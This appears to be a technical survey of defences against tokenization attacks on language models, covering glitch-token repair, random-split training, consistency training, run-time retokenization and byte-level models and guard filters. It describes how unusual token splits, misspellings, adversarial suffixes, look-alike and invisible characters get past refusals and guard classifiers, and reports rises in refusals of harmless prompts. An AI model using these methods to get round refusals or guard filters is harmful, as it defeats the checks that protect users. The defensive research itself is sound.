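Every GlitchPatch replacement is a non-canonical tokenization, and some of these weaken refusals. In this test the benefit was clearly larger than any such harm. But the formula for U doesn't include refusals, so the program could select a split that the model spells perfectly but that makes it refuse harmful requests less often. Adding a few harmful requests to the check questions would be a simple precaution.

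If a service accepts token numbers and tokenizes the text again to remove unusual splits submitted by users, it has to do so before GlitchPatch runs. Doing it afterwards would restore the canonical tokenization, including the glitch tokens.

### Tokens and filters without a repair

Some glitch tokens have no alternative split, including 1,473 in Qwen3.8-27B (5% of the total), mostly single bytes and other short units. GlitchPatch worked more often on tokens with more alternatives, fixing 85.4% of those with one to three possible splits and 98.7% of those with more than fifty. GlitchEdit and GlitchCleaner don't need another split, so a developer could try them on the remaining tokens, but both change the model.

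A GlitchPatch table is valid for only one version of one model. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a tokenizer but need separate tables because they fail on different numbers of tokens. Tang and colleagues advise rebuilding the table whenever the weights or the tokenizer change, including after fine-tuning. This took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. That is a short time for a company that releases a model every few months, but it adds a step to every update, and there would be no obvious sign that an outdated table had stopped working well.

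None of the ten models in the comparison is a dedicated guard classifier, which is the most important gap for text filters. The fall to 2.87% with GlitchEdit is an average for language models, so it can't be assumed to hold for a classifier.

The three tests behind GlitchPatch wouldn't work on a guard that returns only a score, because it can't repeat a token, spell it or give its length. A developer could instead run the guard on sentences that people have already labeled as safe or unsafe, once with the glitch token intact and once with each alternative split, and compare the verdicts. The best split would produce the fewest missed threats and false alarms.

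Until then, repairing only the chatbot could create a blind spot, because the chatbot may start to understand a name that its guard still misreads. Developers should therefore test the guard on the same strings before releasing a repaired chatbot.

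## Trials of changes to training and model design

Repairs such as GlitchPatch fix individual tokens in a finished model, but a developer who still controls the training can change how a model handles tokens in general. Researchers have tried showing a model many tokenizations of the same text, training it to behave the same way on all of them, and building models that receive letters or bytes directly.

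### Random splits in the training text

Stochastic tokenization splits training text at random, so a model trains on many tokenizations of the same string. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) introduced a version for BPE in which the tokenizer randomly skips some merges. With the toy vocabulary, "lowest" normally becomes "low" and "est", but skipping the merge of "lo" and "w" gives "lo", "w" and "est". Researchers first used such methods to make translation systems more robust.

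The developer chooses how often the tokenizer skips a merge, but this only loosely controls the number of extra splits. Steger and colleagues split one sentence 50,000 times with the Llama 3 tokenizer. Skipping 10% of merges added an average of 0.75 splits, while skipping 50% added an average of 22.4, with individual results ranging from 6 to 44.

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) starts from the canonical tokenization instead. The program picks a token at random, replaces it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same text, and repeats. It might split "low" into "lo" and "w", and later split "lo" into "l" and "o". By default, it tries one split for every ten tokens of text. The model's vocabulary stays the same, so a developer can switch the method on or off at any stage of training.

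Sims and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model this way, then fine-tuned it on spelling questions, such as which of four words has the most n's. It quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, while a model with ordinary pretraining did not. BPE-dropout gave only part of the benefit. Developers can also apply the method to a model that is already pretrained. After 30,000 steps of ordinary training, 2,000 more steps with random splits were enough for near-perfect accuracy, but 2,000 more ordinary steps were not.

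The same study trained small models to add long numbers. The StochasTok model solved nearly all problems in four tokenizations, three of which were not used in its training. A model trained with one token per character did equally well on that tokenization but solved almost no problems in the other three.

### From spelling to robustness

Steger and colleagues tested whether random splits also protect a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-1b, a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, on the same kind of spelling questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94.0% correctly. When a program instead chose each question's tokenization at random from all the possible ones, accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points, to about 64%. Random guessing would score about 25%.

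Fine-tuning with StochasTok reduced the accuracy loss to 11.7 points with one extra split for every ten tokens, and to 0.5 points with one for every two. Accuracy on canonical questions stayed near 95%. The finished model is no slower, because the extra splits occur only in training.

StochasTok repeatedly splits tokens in two, so it cannot produce every tokenization. For example, Llama 3's vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", so StochasTok cannot split "revolution" into those three pieces. It also produces some tokenizations more often than others. Steger and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers. StochasTok-Uni chooses the number of splits for each token as StochasTok does, then chooses with equal probability among all the ways to cut the token with that many splits. Uniform-K chooses with equal probability among all tokenizations of the whole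 text at a given distance from the canonical one, including those with pieces that cross the original token boundaries. At one split for every ten tokens, the samplers reduced the loss from 11.7 points to 8.8 and 4.8, respectively.

The samplers matter more against an attacker who searches for the tokenization that makes a wrong answer most likely. This attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily fine-tuned Llama-1b from 94% to 6.1%, far below random guessing. A model fine-tuned with Uniform-K still had 69.6% accuracy. Most of the benefit seems to come from covering more tokenizations. Steger and colleagues found that adding three-way splits to StochasTok, without changing its uneven probabilities, improved robustness to the harder attacks. Evening out the probabilities without adding tokenizations had no significant effect.

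Using random splits from the start of training makes a model worse at predicting canonical text. Steger and colleagues measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. In a 50-million-parameter model, pretraining with one split for every two tokens raised perplexity on canonical text from 29.8 to 53.1. On text split in the same random way, perplexity fell from 474.7 to 30.3. A model trained to predict randomly split text must spread its probability over many splits, as the first proposition of Wolf and colleagues implies. This pretraining alone made the model only mildly more robust, and fine-tuning with random splits afterwards helped much more.

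Even a model with fixed weights can handle unusual tokenizations a little better if the prompt contains examples of them. Steger and colleagues gave Llama-8b ten solved spelling questions before each new one. With canonically tokenized examples, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 70.3% when the new question was randomly tokenized. With randomly tokenized examples, it fell from 87.7% to 81.8%. On six general benchmarks, the same examples raised accuracy on randomly tokenized questions by only 0.5 to 2.7 points.

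All these tests measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is weak evidence about refusals. Wolf and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B with StochasTok on a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts. A modest rate of token splitting lowered the share of unsafe answers under the tokenization attack from 40.0% to 20.5%, and the highest rate they tried lowered it to 4.5%.

But StochasTok also splits the answers in the training data, so the model learned to split its own output. At the highest rate, 42% of its output tokens departed from the canonical tokenization, and at a lower rate 92% did. A monitor that reads output tokens directly would constantly receive unusual splits. Even the modest rate lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 17.3 points.

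### How consistency training works

Wolf and colleagues propose retokenizing only the prompt and keeping the answer in its canonical tokenization, which need not raise the lowest possible loss. Their consistency training uses two copies of a chat model, one of them frozen. The frozen copy receives the canonically tokenized prompt and writes an answer of up to 128 tokens. The other copy, the student, receives the same prompt in another tokenization, followed by the frozen copy's answer. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two copies' predictions at each token of that answer.

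If p is the frozen copy's probability for a possible next token and s is the student's, the difference at one position is

KL = Σ p log(p/s)

summed over all possible next tokens. Suppose that after a harmful request the frozen copy gives 90% to a word that starts a refusal and 10% to a word that starts a helpful answer. The student, given an unusual split, gives each word 50%. The difference is

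0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

and training moves the student towards 90% and 10%. Nobody has to label the request or write a refusal, because the frozen copy already refuses it.

For each prompt, the program draws eight random tokenizations, which have on average 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one. It computes the difference for all eight but trains only on the two largest, along with the canonical prompt:

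loss = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

Here d₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest of the eight other differences. If d₀ is 0.1 and the other eight are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, the loss is (0.1 + 1.5 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.83, while the average of all nine would be 0.53. Including d₀ keeps the student's normal behavior roughly unchanged.

Focusing training on the worst tokenizations mainly saves computation. The most computationally demanding step, working out how to change the weights, runs for three tokenizations instead of nine. When Wolf and colleagues trained on all nine equally, the model was about as robust as when they focused on the worst three.

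Another variant compares internal states instead of predictions. Write h for the frozen copy's state at the last token of the canonical prompt and h′ for the student's state at the last token of the retokenized one. The difference is

‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖²

averaged over the layers. Dividing by ‖h‖² keeps the later layers, whose states are larger, from dominating. This variant needs no answer at all. A third variant also compares the states along the frozen copy's answer.

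### Results on harmful requests

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on 5,600 prompts, of which 1,547 were harmful, and tested it on 200 other harmful requests. They ran a new attack against each trained model, so no model benefited from facing an attack designed for another. The last column of the table shows how often the models refused 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

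| Training | Unsafe answers under attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Copying its own answers, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok, modest rate | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency of predictions (KL) | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency of states at the end of the prompt | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Consistency of predictions (KL), harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |

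The unusual tokenizations account for most of the improvement, since training the model to copy its own answers to canonical prompts did little. The gap between 2.0% and 3.8% is too small to be meaningful, because three training runs of the variant that compares states gave rates from 1.0% to 8.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning stopped the attack equally well but reduced benchmark accuracy more than any form of consistency training. Its high refusal rate comes from one run, and two others gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

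The KL method also reduced unsafe answers in the two smaller models, from 32.0% to 0.5% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5% to 9.5% in Gemma-3-4B.

### What the training prompts must contain

The training needs heavily split prompts. When Wolf and colleagues used StochasTok's lighter splitting, which made prompts only 1.28 times as long, the model trained with the KL method still gave unsafe answers to 16.5% of attacked requests.

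The training also needs harmful prompts. Training on harmless ones alone reduced unsafe answers only from 40.0% to 31.5%, even though it reduced the last-layer distance between the model's states for canonical and randomly retokenized harmful requests by about three quarters. The model had apparently learned to treat the two versions more alike without extending its refusals to the retokenized one. A developer who fine-tunes on ordinary instructions with random splits can therefore expect little protection. Training on harmful prompts alone, however, made the model refuse 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

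Training on many tokenizations of a few prompts works less well than training on a varied collection of prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, with answers sampled at random, the KL method reduced unsafe answers from 39.4% to 2.2%. With one eighth of the prompts and eight times as many tokenizations of each, the rate was 20.6%. On harmful requests from a different collection, the model trained on fewer prompts gave unsafe answers 39.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the original model. The variant that compares states along the answer was much less sensitive to the number of prompts. All of these comparisons come from one model and one training run per setting.

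### The probe and misspelled requests

Consistency training also raised the refusal probe's detection rate, which had been only 31.7% on attacked harmful prompts. Wolf and colleagues trained the probe once, on the original OLMo-2-7B, and applied it unchanged to the new models. It caught 92.1% of the attacked prompts in the model trained to match predictions and 98.4% in the one trained to match states. When consistency training used only harmless prompts, the probe caught 33.3%. The old probe could work on the new models only because the signal it reads was still in the same place, so an operator might be able to keep an existing probe after this training. These figures cover 63 harmful prompts, and the operator would still have to check whether false alarms had increased.

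The benefit extended to misspellings, which the training never included. On harmful requests with eight random letter changes, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 19.5% to zero in the model trained to match predictions and to 1.0% in the one trained to match states. The trained models refused misspelled ordinary instructions no more often than before, so they weren't refusing everything with a typing error. However, refusals of misspelled harmless prompts that look harmful rose by 6.4 points. The benefit for misspellings supports Zheng and colleagues' idea that models read unusual splits as misspellings. When the training used only harmless prompts, the rate of unsafe answers to misspelled harmful requests rose to 26.5%.

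Training protected much less against deliberately chosen letter changes. The attack that searches for the most effective changes succeeded against 50.0% of requests before training, 41.6% after training on predictions, and 46.7% after training on states. For a hosted product that accepts only text, this smaller improvement is more relevant.

### Costs and side effects

Every form of training in the study lowered some benchmark scores. In OLMo-2-7B, the KL method lowered scores by 3.9 points on MMLU, 3.3 on GSM8K and 4.6 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The smaller models lost more, with IFEval scores falling by 21.6 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 22.7 for Gemma-3-4B. Gemma's GSM8K score, originally 74.5%, fell by 54.1 points when training matched states only at the end of the prompt, and by 7.7 points when it also matched them along the answer.

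Some models also became more vulnerable to attacks that add a specially chosen string to the end of a harmful request. The table shows the share of these requests that got unsafe answers.

| Model | No training | Predictions (KL) | States at end of prompt | States along the answer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 76.0% |
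| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 29.5% |

Matching states at the end of the prompt is the only variant that helped in all three models. Gemma's 24.5% overstates the benefit, because 41% of the trained model's answers in this test were garbage, such as one word repeated over and over, which the study counts as safe. The same model also produced garbage for 29% of the harmless prompts, so few people would want to use it.

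Llama-3.2-3B also became more cautious. Its refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 6% to 19% with the KL method and to 11% and 18% with the two variants that match states. Refusals by the other two models stayed about the same. Some of these side effects may depend on details of the recipe. Wolf and colleagues tried other ways to weight the eight tokenizations in Llama, and one of them reduced the refusals to 8% and recovered 7.6 points on IFEval. It took three times as many of the compute-heavy training steps, and the comparison includes only one run per recipe.

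The damage was smallest in the largest of the three models. This is encouraging for bigger systems, but the three models also come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

### Splitting prompts again at run time

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change the tokens just before they reach it. Joining a user's tokens into text and tokenizing it again restores the canonical tokenization. This requires no training and doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts, because their tokens stay the same, but it doesn't protect against misspellings or added strings.

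Random splitting at run time is instead meant to disrupt strings that an attacker has tuned to defeat a model. Such a string may work only in one exact sequence of tokens, so splitting it differently may stop it from working. Wolf and colleagues note that Neel Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues evaluated this defense in 2023 using BPE-dropout.

The later results suggest that this approach carries a serious risk. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, heavy random splitting alone drew unsafe answers from the original OLMo-2-7B in 22.8% of attempts. A service that splits prompts at random would create such inputs itself, even for users who can only type text. A user could also resend the same request until a split worked. If each attempt had an independent 22.8% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once about 73% of the time. Lighter splitting would reduce the risk, but it would also change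 less of the attacker's string. An operator considering this defense should first check how often the model still refuses plain harmful requests after splitting.

### Embeddings that include the letters

A model can also receive spelling information along with its usual tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, published in January 2026, adds a second table with one embedding for each of the 256 possible bytes. For each token, the model looks up the first 16 bytes of its text, adds up their embeddings, rescales the sum, and averages it with the token's ordinary embedding:

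e = ½ · (e_token + (r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … + r₁₆b₁₆) / α)

Here bᵢ is the embedding of the i-th byte, rᵢ rotates it by an amount that depends on its position, and α keeps the sum at about the same size as the token's embedding. Without the rotation, "low" and "owl" would have the same sum. The method doesn't lengthen the sequence and adds negligible computation.

The study trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order. In the largest pair, with about 900 million parameters, accuracy at counting a letter rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. When asked to write a word backwards, both models wrote it forwards, so having the letters in the embedding is not enough for a model to use them in every task.

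The models also reached the same loss as ordinary ones with about 8% less computation, and this reduction stayed roughly constant from the smallest models to the largest. In a smaller model trained on ten times the usual amount of data, the reduction was 12.5%.

The design might also help with glitch tokens. An under-trained token's own embedding is nearly useless, but its byte embeddings are shared with the rest of the vocabulary and get plenty of training. A model could then at least identify the letters of a word like "fortawesome", though it might still not know what the word means. This prediction follows from the design and still needs testing. The study's benchmarks cover spelling, general knowledge, mathematics and code, but not refusals or harmful content.

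### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model reads text as a sequence of bytes instead of using a learned vocabulary. Its only symbols are the 256 possible bytes, so it can receive "revolution" in just one way, as ten numbers. The attack that uses non-canonical tokenizations to get past refusals is therefore impossible. The model also has no long, rare vocabulary entries that could become glitch tokens.

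A model that reads bytes needs more computation, because a typical token covers about four bytes and the model therefore has about four times as many positions to process. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) describes several designs that shorten the sequence inside the model. Charformer, for example, condenses the bytes before most of the processing, and the Byte Latent Transformer groups them into patches of varying length according to how predictable the text is. These groupings resemble tokens, but the model computes them from the text, so a user cannot submit different ones.

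*Byte Language Models*, from October 2026, compares plain byte models with token models under controlled conditions. The byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but always worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. The byte models were also near-perfect at spelling and editing, and better than the token models at reading text in images.

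Byte models' advantage in general prediction comes largely from their additional computation. When the researchers ran text through the token model's layers four times, most of the gap in prediction disappeared. The researchers also reduced the computation byte models need by activating only part of the network for each byte. One such byte model with one billion parameters predicted text better than an ordinary token model with three billion.

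*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) finds that the efficiency gap between byte and token models shrinks with size for models that write text from left to right, as most chatbots do. The gap remains large for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden parts of a text in varying order. The study suggests that isolated bytes give these models too little context to work out a word. The shrinking gap in left-to-right models is compatible with the finding that token models perform better at equal computation, because the gap may not close completely.

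Byte models seem to develop something like tokens on their own. In *Byte Language Models*, when a model copied a string of words without spaces, its middle layers drew mostly on a few positions near the ends of the words. The researchers could then merge bytes into groups of about four for a quarter of the layers, without retraining, and lose little accuracy. The model still receives every letter, but it may not keep each one equally accessible in every layer. A probe on a byte model would therefore need its own tests for blind spots.

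### Byte-level safety filters

Developers tried building text filters that read individual characters well before the current language models. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) describes a model trained to restore disguised words from their letters and context. The model needed context because a word like "duck" can be a disguised swear word or a bird. Developers using this method had to know in advance what kinds of changes people would make to words.

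Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, provides the best evidence from a deployed byte-level filter. In December 2021, it began using a byte-level model for ten new languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which is based on Charformer. At each byte, the model scores how useful blocks of one to four bytes are and mixes them according to those scores. It then halves the sequence length before the main layers.

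Accuracy here is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across twelve languages, the byte model averaged 0.919. The best token-based model averaged 0.906, and one built for online comments averaged 0.840. In English, the specialized model was slightly ahead of the byte model, at 0.982 to 0.977.

In one test, a program disguised English comments by replacing up to half of their letters with similar-looking symbols or, for vowels, sometimes deleting them. The models did about equally well on the original comments. The byte model, which reads bytes instead of tokens, did best at every level of disguise, though its accuracy also fell as more letters were disguised. Further training on comments with 30% of their letters disguised brought it back to its original accuracy of 0.860. A token-based model with the same training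 reached 0.845, which was 0.021 below its original accuracy. The training helped both models, and its effect was larger than the byte model's advantage over the token-based one. Part of that advantage may come from differences in the models' designs and training data.

The filter was fast enough for everyday use. A version with 102 million parameters handled 1,000 comments per second on one of Google's chips, with a typical delay of 45 milliseconds. Computing requirements are therefore a weaker objection to a byte-level filter than to a byte-level chatbot, because a filter can be small and doesn't generate text.

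Detecting toxic online comments is a different problem from detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, and these results predate the tokenization attacks. *Byte Language Models* compares current designs on spelling, general knowledge and images, but not on safety classification. A useful trial would train two guard models on the same labeled requests, one reading tokens and one reading bytes, and compare their errors on plain, misspelled and disguised versions of the requests.

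### Look-alike and invisible characters in a byte model

A model that reads bytes receives the exact characters in a text, but no information about what they look like on a screen. The Latin "o" is byte 111, while the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is the pair 208, 190, so a byte-level filter has to learn from examples that the two look the same, just as a token-based one does. It may see few examples of any particular substitution.

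Invisible characters also remain in a byte model's input. If a sender puts a tag character inside "funding", the model receives eleven bytes instead of seven. The seven original bytes remain in order, which should make the word easier to recognize than when a tokenizer replaces its usual token with unfamiliar pieces, but the model has to learn to skip the other four. An operator can remove the extra bytes by cleaning the text first, and a byte-level filter needs this step as much as any other filter does.
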